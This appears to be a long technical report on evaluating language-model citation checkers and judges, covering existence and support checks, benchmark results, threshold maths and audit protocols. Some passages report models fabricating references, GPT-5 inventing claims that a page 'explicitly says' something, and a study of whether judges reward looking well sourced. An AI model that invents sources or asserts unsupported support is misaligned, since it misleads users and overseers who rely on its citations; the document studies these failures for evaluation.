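*GhostCite* tested whether an operator could check that a reference is real by asking a language model. Each of 13 models from 2024 and 2025 judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references from the paper's audit, with web search switched on. The models averaged 38% accuracy, and only one beat the 50% expected from guessing.

That model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56%. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones (88%). At these rates, if a paper had 40 references and one was fabricated, ERNIE would flag the fabricated one and about 34 real ones, so the operator would still have to look up about 35 of the 40.

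The other scores are oddly low. On average the models accepted 30% of the valid references and 54% of the invalid ones, whereas a model with no information about the references would accept both kinds equally often. The choice of references may partly explain this, because some invalid references in published papers are slightly wrong versions of well-known titles, which a model might recognise and accept.

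Newer models did much better on HALLMARK, which Kim and colleagues built to compare checkers on equal terms. It contains 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are real papers, mostly from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The others have one of 14 kinds of error, most of them based on cases from audits such as the audit of NeurIPS papers. The table shows results on the main set of 1,119 references. The last column is calculated from the first two for a pool in which 2% of references are bad, the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

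| Checker | Bad references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
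| bibtex-updater (fixed rules) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

We can calculate the probability that a flagged reference is bad in the same way as P(true | citation) in the first section. When nearly all the references are real, the false-alarm rate matters most. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch about the same share of bad references, but DeepSeek would produce four times as many flags for a person to check.

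The share of bad references is much lower in published papers than in model-written answers. *GhostCite* confirmed 739 invalid references among 2.2 million in published papers, or about 1 in 3,000. At that rate, fewer than 1% of flags would be right, even for the best system in the table. *GhostCite* also tested 13 models on supplying computer science references, and between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. With 14% bad references, about half of Opus 4.7's flags would be right. A checker that raises too many false alarms to screen published papers may therefore still work well on model-written answers.

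### What the checkers miss

Nearly every model had the most trouble spotting real titles listed with another paper's authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Spotting either error takes exact knowledge of the paper. Models caught most of the cruder errors, such as placeholder author names and venues that don't exist.

Recent papers caused many of the false alarms. On a separate set of references that included real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of the real ones. Eight of the models flagged between 60% and 89%, apparently treating unfamiliar papers as fake. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 7% and 12%. They may be better calibrated or may have seen these papers in training. Kim and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations.

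The false-alarm rates are also unstable. Rewording the prompt moved them by 10 to 37 percentage points for the same model, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Opus 4.7's rate on the main set rose from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026, after unannounced changes to the hosted service, so an operator can't assume that a published rate still holds.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43% of real references when it had search tools, over three times its rate without them in the same round of tests. Models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks many real papers.

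The two-stage system in the last row of the table avoids this by first running bibtex-updater, a program that marks each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. The language model then investigates only the uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside HALLMARK's list of errors, so they treat its results as an upper limit. Nobody has tested the design with a different first stage. The two-stage system's lead also depends on what counts as fabricated. If flagging a real work with some wrong details counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater does better alone.

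### Judging support from the cited passage

A citation that passes the existence check often fails the support check. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that write research reports from web searches. Among the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of the cited statements were accurate according to the source. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of biomedical research questions, one judge model rated 16% of citations with a valid identifier as leading to a paper that didn't support the claim, and a second rated 11% that way. These judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the body of a paper.

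To check support, the operator first splits the answer into claims and decides which claims each citation covers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a citation cover only the nearest preceding sentence that makes a claim. Mistakes at this stage affect the verdict. For example, the checking tool *RefVerifier* (2026) included unrelated earlier sentences in some of the claims it extracted, and no source could be expected to support those claims.

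The next step is to retrieve the cited passage, ideally the exact page or section. If the citation is to a whole document, the judge needs all of it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that keeping only the opening of each passage makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

The judge should then receive little besides the claim and the passage. If the judge's background knowledge already confirms the claim, it may rate the passage as supporting the claim when it doesn't. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) spreads its 624 test cases over 25 topics, from sourdough baking to black holes, to limit how much background knowledge helps. Withholding the result of the existence check also makes sense, given how readily Shah and colleagues' judges relied on a reassuring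 record.

Finally, the judge records one of four verdicts. The table illustrates them with invented findings about the claim that barn owls catch fewer voles on windy nights.

| Verdict | Finding in the cited passage |
|---|---|
| Full support | Owls caught fewer voles as the wind rose |
| Partial support | Young owls caught fewer voles as the wind rose, and the study included no adults |
| No support | Owls called less often on windy nights |
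| Contradiction | Owls caught more voles as the wind rose |

Sorting citation errors into finer categories can help writers fix them. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes three errors: the cited paper is on an unrelated topic, it is on the right topic but never discusses the claim, or the writer misreported its figures. The writer needs to replace an irrelevant paper but only has to correct a misreported figure. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal reports, checks separately whether the report describes the source faithfully and whether the source supports the claim.

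A program can also reject verdicts that the judge hasn't backed up. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a "supported" verdict stands only if the judge has rated at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

### The right case, but the wrong page

Language-model judges are good at noticing a source on the wrong subject but much worse at noticing the wrong passage from the right source. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested this with real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. Some test items replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, while others changed only the page number. The judge saw the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, then decided whether the citation supported the statement.

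Across 14 model configurations, the judges caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The wrong-page figures may slightly understate the judges' ability, since a wrong page can support the statement by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time.

In one item, a court opinion quoted a ruling that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation led to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted it, claiming that the page "explicitly says" something similar. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses included an invented statement of this kind. In 92% of the misses where the paragraph contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page. A simple text search could have flagged those cases,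 so an operator should check quotations with a program before asking a judge model about the meaning.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the judge to look for quoted words on the page, not to settle for a shared topic, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. For five models tested on court opinions, the table lists the rate of wrong pages caught, then the rate of valid citations flagged. The d' values are calculated from Verma's rates.

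| Model | Basic prompt | d' | Stricter prompt | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% / 34.9% | 0.66 | 77.5% / 49.3% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% / 11.6% | 1.33 | 68.8% / 16.9% | 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% / 4.1% | 1.39 | 51.5% / 5.1% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% / 11.9% | 1.41 | 77.9% / 36.4% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% / 11.0% | 1.39 | 67.7% / 13.7% | 1.55 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages. Opus 4.6 caught the fewest because it had a higher threshold for flagging a citation, although it was much better at telling good citations from bad ones.

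Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more sceptical overall but not more selective. The rates suggest a slight gain in selectivity. On court opinions, d' rose for 12 of the 14 configurations, stayed level for one and fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains are mostly small and may not carry over to other errors, because the stricter prompt included an example of the exact mistake being tested.

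### Claims stronger than their source

A passage can be relevant and still too weak for the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each passage with two versions of a claim, one that the passage justifies and one that goes slightly too far. For example, one passage reports that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim is that they were. Other stronger claims turn a correlation into a cause, a range into a single number, or a finding about children into one about all patients.

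Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated how well the passage supported each version of the claim. In 47.2% of 792 comparisons, the stronger claim scored at least as high as the justified one, so the scores gave a writer no reason to prefer the careful wording. The judges could answer only "fully", "partially" or "not supported", and the figure includes ties, such as when a judge called both versions partially supported. It therefore doesn't measure how often judges fully accepted an overstatement.

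Asking the judges whether the passage justified the full strength of the claim cut the failure rate to 24.5%. A short version of this instruction worked as well as one that listed the types of overstatement, while a prompt with irrelevant criteria left the rate at 50.9%. So the judges could often detect overstatement, but the question "does this source support the claim?" didn't prompt them to check for it.

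### When support judges disagree

The share of citations found to be unsupported can depend heavily on which verifier is used. When Goo and colleagues ran five automatic verifiers on the same cited answers to scientific questions, that share ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

Three of the verifiers also judged the same 300 cited sentences. Their agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on supported citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 on unsupported ones. Suppose, for example, that two verifiers each flag 20 of the 300 sentences and have 6 flags in common. Their agreement on flags is (2 × 6) / (20 + 20) = 0.30. They also both accept 266 sentences, so their agreement on supported citations is (2 × 266) / (280 + 280) = 0.95. Overall agreement looks high because most citations are supported, but each verifier accepts 14 of the 20 sentences the other flags.

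Comparing the verifiers with human ("gold") labels helps explain why they disagree. On 208 labelled claims from SciFact, a scientific fact-checking set, a small model called AttrScore accepted 90% of supported claims and 46% of unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted 46% and 8%, and a third verifier accepted 25% and 3%. The verifiers were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, as measured by d' (1.38, 1.30 and 1.21), and differed mainly in how much support they required.

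Goo and colleagues infer that most of the higher unsupported rates on real answers come from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. The SciFact rates alone can't establish this. A verifier that rejected 75% of the supported citations in these answers would report at least 70% of all their citations as unsupported, but the reported rate was 18%. The citations in the answers must have been much easier to judge than the SciFact claims, so the share of false rejections is unknown.

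Gold labels can also be used to set the threshold for flagging. The operator collects citations that people have judged unsupported, has the verifier score each one, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *n* such citations and a target catch rate of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90, and the operator flags every citation that scores at or below the 90th-lowest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population, it is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among the labelled ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. This works for any verifier, though a poor one will flag more good citations to reach the target.

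The guarantee fails if the labelled examples are too easy. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using unrelated passages from the same paper as the unsupported examples. On SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage is closer to the claim, that threshold caught only 37%. Labelling unsupported citations from the operator's own system restores the guarantee, but then more citations need review. Goo and colleagues report that a 90% target means reviewing about 3% to 6% of citations for the two research systems they tested, but this estimate uses the threshold based on easy cases and is probably too low for real errors.

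### Quotations that leave out part of the claim

Some systems attach an exact quotation to each claim to make checking easier. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of American heart and diabetes guidelines, along with 222 clinical questions, and told them to support every claim with a quotation. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A judge model then assessed support for each claim, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations. On a sample of 70 cases, the judge agreed well with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81), who had both co-written the study.

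The table gives percentages of all the claims each model made.

| Model | Accurate quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

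Claude Opus 5 scores almost perfectly if partial support counts as support, and poorly if it doesn't. A judge limited to "supported" or "unsupported" would have to label each of the 60% of the model's claims that are partly supported as one or the other, and the operator wouldn't see that this choice decided the result. People also disagree about what counts as full support. One user of *RefVerifier* would have marked about a third of its "partial support" cases as fully supported.

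Most claims that weren't fully supported included details missing from the quotation. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation supported only the aspirin, not the starting date. Such details were often elsewhere in the guideline. When the model that served as the judge searched the sections Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Because the same model did both the judging and the search, an error it tends to make could affect both figures.

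Opus 5's low score therefore mainly reflects how much it quoted. Its claims were longer than GPT-5.4's, which explains part of the gap, but it also scored lower on claims of similar length. A reader would have to open the guideline to verify most of its claims, even though the guideline usually supports them.

### Why neither check shows that a claim is true

A false claim can pass both the existence check and the support check. For example, an answer could cite Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper and state as fact that vaccination is linked to autism. The paper exists, and a lenient judge might accept that it supports the claim. Less extreme cases are more common, such as a careful study that reached a wrong result by chance or, as Zhang and colleagues note, a guideline that has gone out of date.

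A true claim can also have a bad citation, such as a made-up textbook cited for the fact that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. Wang and colleagues told annotators to ignore whether a claim was true and consider only what the passage justified, so a true claim could count as an overstatement.

Goo and colleagues tested whether their verifier could predict the conclusions of medical studies. Its agreement with the correct conclusions was near zero (a kappa of 0.02 on 843 questions). They had expected this because they designed the verifier to judge whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The result is weak evidence that the verifier works this way, though, because one that couldn't handle these questions would also have scored near zero.

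The two checks are still useful evidence about truth. A judge that accepted only the cited claims in the first section's invented pool whose citations passed both checks would make just nine errors in 90 verdicts. It would reject six true claims because of their references and accept three false ones because their sources were wrong. The six true claims need better references, while the three false ones need correcting even though their citations passed both checks. The operator can tell which repair is needed only by recording existence, support and truth separately.

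## How to assemble and audit an evaluation protocol

An operator who reads every answer can tolerate a judge that overrates or underrates citations. The same judge does more damage when its scores are used to rank or train models, because few people then look at individual verdicts, so those uses justify a slower procedure. The judge first rules on each claim without its citations, and the operator stores that verdict. Only then does the judge see the results of separate checks on whether the cited works exist and support the claim. Most of the evidence for this procedure covers individual steps rather than the full sequence.

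### What a careless judge might teach

Naboulsi tested part of the argument that careless judging teaches models to fabricate, and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The 900 questions covered American case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited sources, and a third asked for sources that don't exist. Twelve open models answered every question under four different instructions. Three were base models, trained only to predict text. The other nine were versions of those three, post-trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

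The post-trained models included a fabricated citation in 39.5% of answers to the plain question, and in 68.9% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised the rate only to 47.1%, so length explains a small part of the increase. The base models' rate fell from 15.8% to 2.5%, mainly because they stopped citing. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, behaved like the post-trained ones.

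These results could mean that models were rewarded for looking well sourced, or that they were simply following instructions. Two other findings make the reward explanation less convincing. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions whose sources are real but obscure, but it did not, with either twelve models or fifteen. Most of the increase in fabrication was also already present after the first stage of post-training, when a model imitates example answers and no judge scores the model's own answers.

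Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would prefer the answers with more fabrication. He gave a simple preference model four surface features of each answer: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and the venues each looked. The preference model chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs, and in 78.8% of the pairs where the citation counts differed by at most one.

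The controls for this experiment were weak. Base answers averaged 0.09 citations and post-trained answers 1.31, so a difference of one usually meant one citation against none. When the counts were equal, the preference fell to 51.6%, with 856 ties in 904 pairs. A comparison between two stages of post-training should have shown no preference, but it gave 64.7% because citation counts were still rising between them. The preference model's choices therefore mostly reflected the number of citations. Half of its training answers came from post-trained models, and it seems to have learned which features mark such answers. If so, the 85.8% is weak evidence about the reward models that developers use.

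Real judges don't all reward more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. Researchers had voted on the pairs, and four open models then judged them. For each standard deviation by which an answer's citation count exceeded its rival's, Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four trained as a reward model, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose it. Llama 3.3 70B was 2.1 points less likely, and Gemma and Qwen showed no clear effect. All four preferred answers that drew on more varied sources. The estimates for citation count hold this variety constant, so the penalty may fall mainly on citing the same works repeatedly. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that a developer who switches judges could unintentionally change what training rewards.

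Naboulsi's fabrication rates also depend on an imperfect checker. A program that searched bibliographic databases agreed with Naboulsi's own labels on only 46% of 50 citations. Adding a judge model with web search raised agreement to 96%, but labeling every citation real would have reached 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the combined system found 78% of the fabrications. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the jump from 39.5% to 68.9%, though the exact percentages are uncertain. Since Naboulsi never changed the reward during training, the study can't show that reward causes fabrication.

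### Judge the claim without its citations

The first step is to remove references, links and source names, and ask the judge whether each claim is true. For example, "According to Smith (2015), barn owls catch fewer voles on windy nights" becomes "Barn owls catch fewer voles on windy nights." The evidence an answer gives for a claim can stay, because when Zhao and colleagues tested parts of a citation separately, the full citation and the source titles alone influenced judges most, and the evidence text without its source names could not account for the effect.

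Their pairwise experiments are the most direct test of removal. They also tried it on 50 pairs of financial answers in which the cited answer skipped a step in the arithmetic. When instructed to call a tie whenever the final answers matched, the three commercial judges missed the difference in at least 91% of comparisons. After converting the answers into records without source names, the judges chose the more complete answer in at least 98%.

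For single-claim verdicts, the uncited baseline in AuthorityBench gives a rough idea of what removing citations would do. Fabricated citations apparently made Claude Haiku 4.5 reject more claims, both true and false, so removing them would keep many true claims from being rejected but also let more false ones through. The baseline is only an approximation because Khurana and colleagues started with uncited claims and did not strip citations from finished answers.

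Zhao and colleagues' method cost about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5, versus roughly $3.50 with a single call per comparison. A program that deletes bracketed references is much cheaper but misses sources named within a sentence. Either method can damage the claim, so the operator should compare a sample of stripped claims with the originals.

When the source is the only evidence for a claim, the final verdict should not be based on the judge's answer with the source removed. The judges tested by Metales and colleagues, for example, could not recognise true claims about invented people without a news report. A judge has the same problem with a recent event or an obscure measurement. In these cases, its first verdict, given without the source, should be "cannot tell", and the decision should depend on the source.

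A judge needs to see the source when the operator wants to know whether an answer is faithful to it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its sources didn't say, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts, but it identified the error once it could read the passage. On a larger set of such cases, three judges averaged between 56.5% and 58.7% accuracy across faulty and sound items without the source, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Guessing would give 50%.

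The operator should also avoid sending the first verdict back to the writer as a correction. In the same paper, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that saw neither the user's request nor the detailed requirements. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Feedback from a judge that saw the request but not the requirements did nearly as much harm. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%.

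### Run the two checks, then show the judge the results

The existence and support checks should run without access to the judge's first verdict, and the judge should give that verdict without seeing their results. Shah and colleagues' counts allow an estimate of the benefit of this separation. The table compares two setups. In the first, the judge's prompt includes their incomplete record. In the second, whose results are calculated, the judge reads only the two texts, a program looks up the record, and an objection from either counts. Each cell gives the number of wrong answers caught out of 48, then the number of false alarms on 48 decoys.

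| Judge | Record in the prompt | Judge and lookup kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 / 0 | 47 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 / 0 | 47 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 / 4 | 41 / 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 / 0 | 37 / 6 |

Keeping them separate helps every judge catch more errors but also causes more false alarms. It is especially useful for Gemma, because warning Gemma about gaps in the record helped it catch only a few of the errors it had started to miss.

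After storing the first verdict, the operator shows the judge the full claim, the cited passage and the results of the checks, and asks for a second verdict. The operator should report exactly what each check established, such as "the article exists, but its support for this claim is unverified". An "unverified" label helped three of the four judges tested by Shah and colleagues, but it also led to more false alarms. That label described the operator's record rather than the writer's citation.

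The judge doesn't need the whole source if the operator selects the right part. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that judges found with all of it. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising the number of mistaken complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. A support check that fetches the wrong page can therefore make a judge object to a correct claim.

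Giving the judge a search tool is simpler, but it doesn't reliably improve the verdict. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of claims about US Supreme Court cases, measured 60.0% accuracy for a model without web search and 57.4% with it. The search sometimes returned cases only loosely related to the claim. *CiteGuard* (2025) explores retrieval for judges that must assess a citation without the cited passage. The *CaseFacts* comparison doesn't show whether search makes a judge less responsive to citations. Testing that would require running the same claims with and without citations, both with the tool and without it.

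With these steps, an answer with five claims and one citation for each needs 15 model calls instead of one: five first verdicts, five support checks and five second verdicts. It also needs five database lookups. An operator who cares only about correctness can limit the checks to claims that the judge rejected or couldn't assess, plus a random sample of those it accepted. The checks are of little use when no catalogue covers the sources, as with a company's internal documents, unless the operator can supply the documents.

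### Separate scores, and room for "cannot verify"

The operator should score correctness and sourcing separately, preferably in separate calls so that an impressive reference can't raise both scores. *L-MARS* (2025) tested a system that searches for legal sources before answering. On 594 bar-exam questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 55.2% correctly without the system, and 55.9% or 54.4% with it, depending on the search service. Because accuracy hardly changed, it gave no indication of whether the citations were sound, and the researchers audited those separately. This supports reporting two scores, but the study didn't test whether separate scoring makes a judge's correctness verdicts less sensitive to citations.

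Separate scores also help in training. If each supported citation earns a point, the writer can still gain by adding more citations, which Naboulsi's preference model rewarded. Scoring the share of claims with adequate support removes that incentive, although a writer can raise the share by making fewer or safer claims. When an application needs a single decision, the operator can set a rule in advance, such as requiring a medical answer to pass on both scores.

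Judges and checkers should also be able to answer "cannot verify", although Metales and colleagues found that the effect of this option varies between judges. A judge can also apply the label inconsistently. Naboulsi had a search-using judge assess 500 citations twice with identical prompts. In one half of the sample, the judge labelled 33 citations unverifiable the first time. The second time, it labelled 14 of them real, 14 fabricated and only five unverifiable.

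"Cannot verify" also covers different problems. In a larger set of 6,852 citations, Naboulsi's judge labelled 188 unverifiable, and in about a quarter of those cases it reported that a website had refused access. The checker should record why it couldn't decide, because a failed search of several complete catalogues is evidence against a citation, while a paywall is not. "Cannot verify" is an unsuitable option when the operator must rank every answer, and a judge that uses it too often leaves the checking to people.

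### Decide which cases a person should see

The first verdict and the citation checks together determine what should happen to a claim.

| First verdict | Citation passes both checks | Citation fails or can't be checked |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accept | Accept the claim, but repair or remove the citation |
| Cannot tell | Accept if the source is reliable enough for the purpose | Withhold, or send to a person if the claim matters |
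| False | Send to a person | Reject |

A person should review claims that the judge marks false despite a supporting source, because the judge's knowledge may be out of date or the source may be mistaken. If the judge's verdict changes after it reads the passage, the reviewer should see both verdicts and the sentence that led to the change.

Software can repair some failed citations without a person. When a citation fails, Goo and colleagues' system searches the other passages the writer retrieved, proposes the best match, and checks whether it supports the claim. The system flags the citation only if the replacement fails too. It can only use sources the writer already had, and a verifier that accepts weak support will also accept weak replacements.

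A majority vote among several verifiers is cheaper than human review but cannot replace it. Goo and colleagues point out that a vote combines the verifiers' different standards without showing which is right. People still have to label some cases to establish that.

Reviewers should also see some cases on which the judge and checks agree. Naboulsi's original procedure accepted every citation that the database program classified as real and sent only the others to the judge model. A hand check of 20 citations accepted without this second check found that only 12 were correct. When the judge model reversed the program's classification and accepted a citation as real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. If 2% of agreed cases are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

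### What a change in threshold costs

Whether a citation effect justifies this work depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The hypothetical judge from the section on matched answers accepted 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones without citations, but accepted 88% and 32% when fabricated citations were attached. Suppose it judges 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false.

| | No citations | Fabricated citations | Change |
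|---|---|---|---|
| False answers passed | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Correct answers rejected | 180 | 108 | −72 |

Adding citations makes the judge pass 12 more errors and reject 72 fewer correct answers. Since 72 / 12 = 6, the shift does net harm only if passing an error is more than six times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. That could easily be true for medical advice and false for suggestions for further reading.

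More generally, let *f* be the share of answers that are false, Δ*T* the rise in the acceptance rate for true answers, and Δ*F* the rise for false ones. Readier acceptance does harm when

cost of a passed error / cost of a wrongful rejection > ((1 − *f*) / *f*) × (Δ*T* / Δ*F*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 × (0.08 / 0.12) = 6. If half the answers were false, it would be 0.67, and the same shift would do harm even if accepting a false answer were slightly less serious than rejecting a true one. If only 1% were false, it would be 66. For the judge that accepted 40% of false claims but no more true ones, Δ*T* is zero, so the shift does harm whatever the relative weight of the two errors.

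The same calculation works for a judge that becomes stricter. By the earlier figures, fabricated citations lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptance of true claims by 15 points and of false claims by about 6.5 points. Among these 1,000 answers, it would reject 135 more correct ones and catch six or seven more errors. That would be worthwhile only if passing one error did more harm than about 21 wrongful rejections.

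Once the operator has estimated the costs, they can also be used to set the pass mark. If *R* is the cost ratio on the left of the inequality and the normal model of signal detection holds, the best threshold is

*c* = ln(*R* × *f* / (1 − *f*)) / d'.

With 10% false answers and a d' of 1.68, the best threshold is 0 when *R* is 9, which matches the judge's threshold without citations. When *R* is 6, the best threshold is −0.24, between the judge's two thresholds. Because the best threshold depends on *f*, the share of false answers, an operator should recalculate it when the writing model changes.

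The trade-off may be easier to estimate when a person reviews every rejected answer. The judge rejects 260 of the 1,000 answers without citations and 176 with them. At five minutes per review, the 84 fewer rejections save seven hours but let 12 more errors through. An operator can then decide whether saving 35 minutes of review is worth each additional error.

The calculation assumes a fixed set of answers. In training, a writer that learns to get approval by inventing references will attach them to more false claims, so the number of errors the judge passes can grow after the operator has measured it.

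### The recurring audit

The operator audits the protocol by mixing seeded items, whose correct verdicts are already known, with ordinary cases. The seeded items should cover all four citation cases, each with both true and false claims. The table shows what a wrong correctness verdict might indicate. A single mistake is weak evidence, so the operator should look for patterns across many items.

| Citation | Rejecting a true claim may indicate | Accepting a false claim may indicate |
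|---|---|---|
| None | Missing knowledge | Missing knowledge |
| Supporting | Hostility to citations | Treating support as proof of truth |
| Irrelevant | Doubt about the source spreading to the claim | Trust in any real reference |
| Fabricated | Doubt about the source spreading to the claim | Trust in the look of a reference |

Retracted studies and outdated guidelines can provide false claims that have supporting citations. Well-cited true claims are easier to find, and an audit needs plenty of them so that it isn't one-sided like Yin and colleagues' authority test.

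Seeded items also show whether a checker uses all its categories. Naboulsi planned to report separately how often models cited a real work for a claim that wasn't in it. The judge never used the label for this error, so the planned comparison was impossible. Testing the judge on a few dozen citations known to be irrelevant could have exposed the problem before the main run.

A larger audit can detect smaller changes. If a judge accepts 80% of 50 true claims, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 200 claims, it is about 5.5 points. Repeating the same items also helps detect smaller changes, because the operator can compare verdicts claim by claim. Some items should be new each time, and all of them should stay private, since a published test can end up in a later model's training data.

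The operator should repeat the audit after any change to the judge's model, its prompt, the search tool or the program that extracts citations. Regular audits are also necessary because a judge can change without the operator's knowledge. In Naboulsi's run of 31,980 judged citations, the judge called 37% fabricated in the early part and 49% in the middle, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. The judge also searched less in the middle part, where it reached 13% of its verdicts without a search or any other check, compared with under 2% before. Later its searching returned to normal, but it still called 50% of citations fabricated.

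An operator monitoring the amount of searching would have seen a warning in the middle period and then a false sign that the problem was over. Repeating a fixed set of seeded items would have tested the verdicts directly. Naboulsi's logs had no timestamps, so the timing had to be inferred from the order of the records. An operator should log the time, model version, prompt, searches and pages opened for every verdict.

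### Signs that a judge has become hostile to citations

A change meant to make a judge more careful can make it reject cited claims indiscriminately. Suppose an operator adds a stern warning about fake references and runs an audit with 100 invented items in each group.

| Seeded items | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| True, no citation | 80 | 80 |
| True, supporting citation | 90 | 55 |
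| True, fabricated citation | 88 | 50 |
| False, no citation | 20 | 20 |
| False, fabricated citation | 32 | 5 |

The warning moved the judge's threshold without improving discrimination, so the last row is misleading on its own. The judge now rejects 95 of the false claims with fabricated citations instead of 68, but it also rejects far more true claims, and d' for claims with fabricated citations is 1.64 both before and after. If all 1,000 answers in the pool had fabricated citations, the warning would stop 27 more errors but cause 342 more wrongful rejections.

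The fall from 90 to 55 for true claims with supporting citations is the clearest sign, and bad references can't explain it. The uncited rows didn't change, so the judge hasn't become stricter in general.

The judge's "cannot verify" verdicts can reveal the same problem. If it gives this verdict more often on supporting citations after the operator has supplied the relevant passages, missing evidence is unlikely to be the cause. Its written reasons may also reveal the problem, for example if it starts calling real articles suspicious, but the problem can exist without such remarks.

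In pairwise comparisons, a judge biased against citations chooses the uncited answer when both are equally good, or stops choosing the better answer once a sound citation is added to it. An increase in ties is harder to interpret because a tie is correct when the answers are equivalent. The operator should therefore count ties separately for pairs in which people have agreed that one answer is better.

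If an audit finds hostility, the operator can rerun the same items with the earlier prompt. If that restores the lost acceptances, the new wording was probably responsible; otherwise, the model or its tools may have changed. Until the operator finds the cause, the verdicts the judge gives without seeing citations are the safer measure of correctness, except for claims it can't assess without a source.
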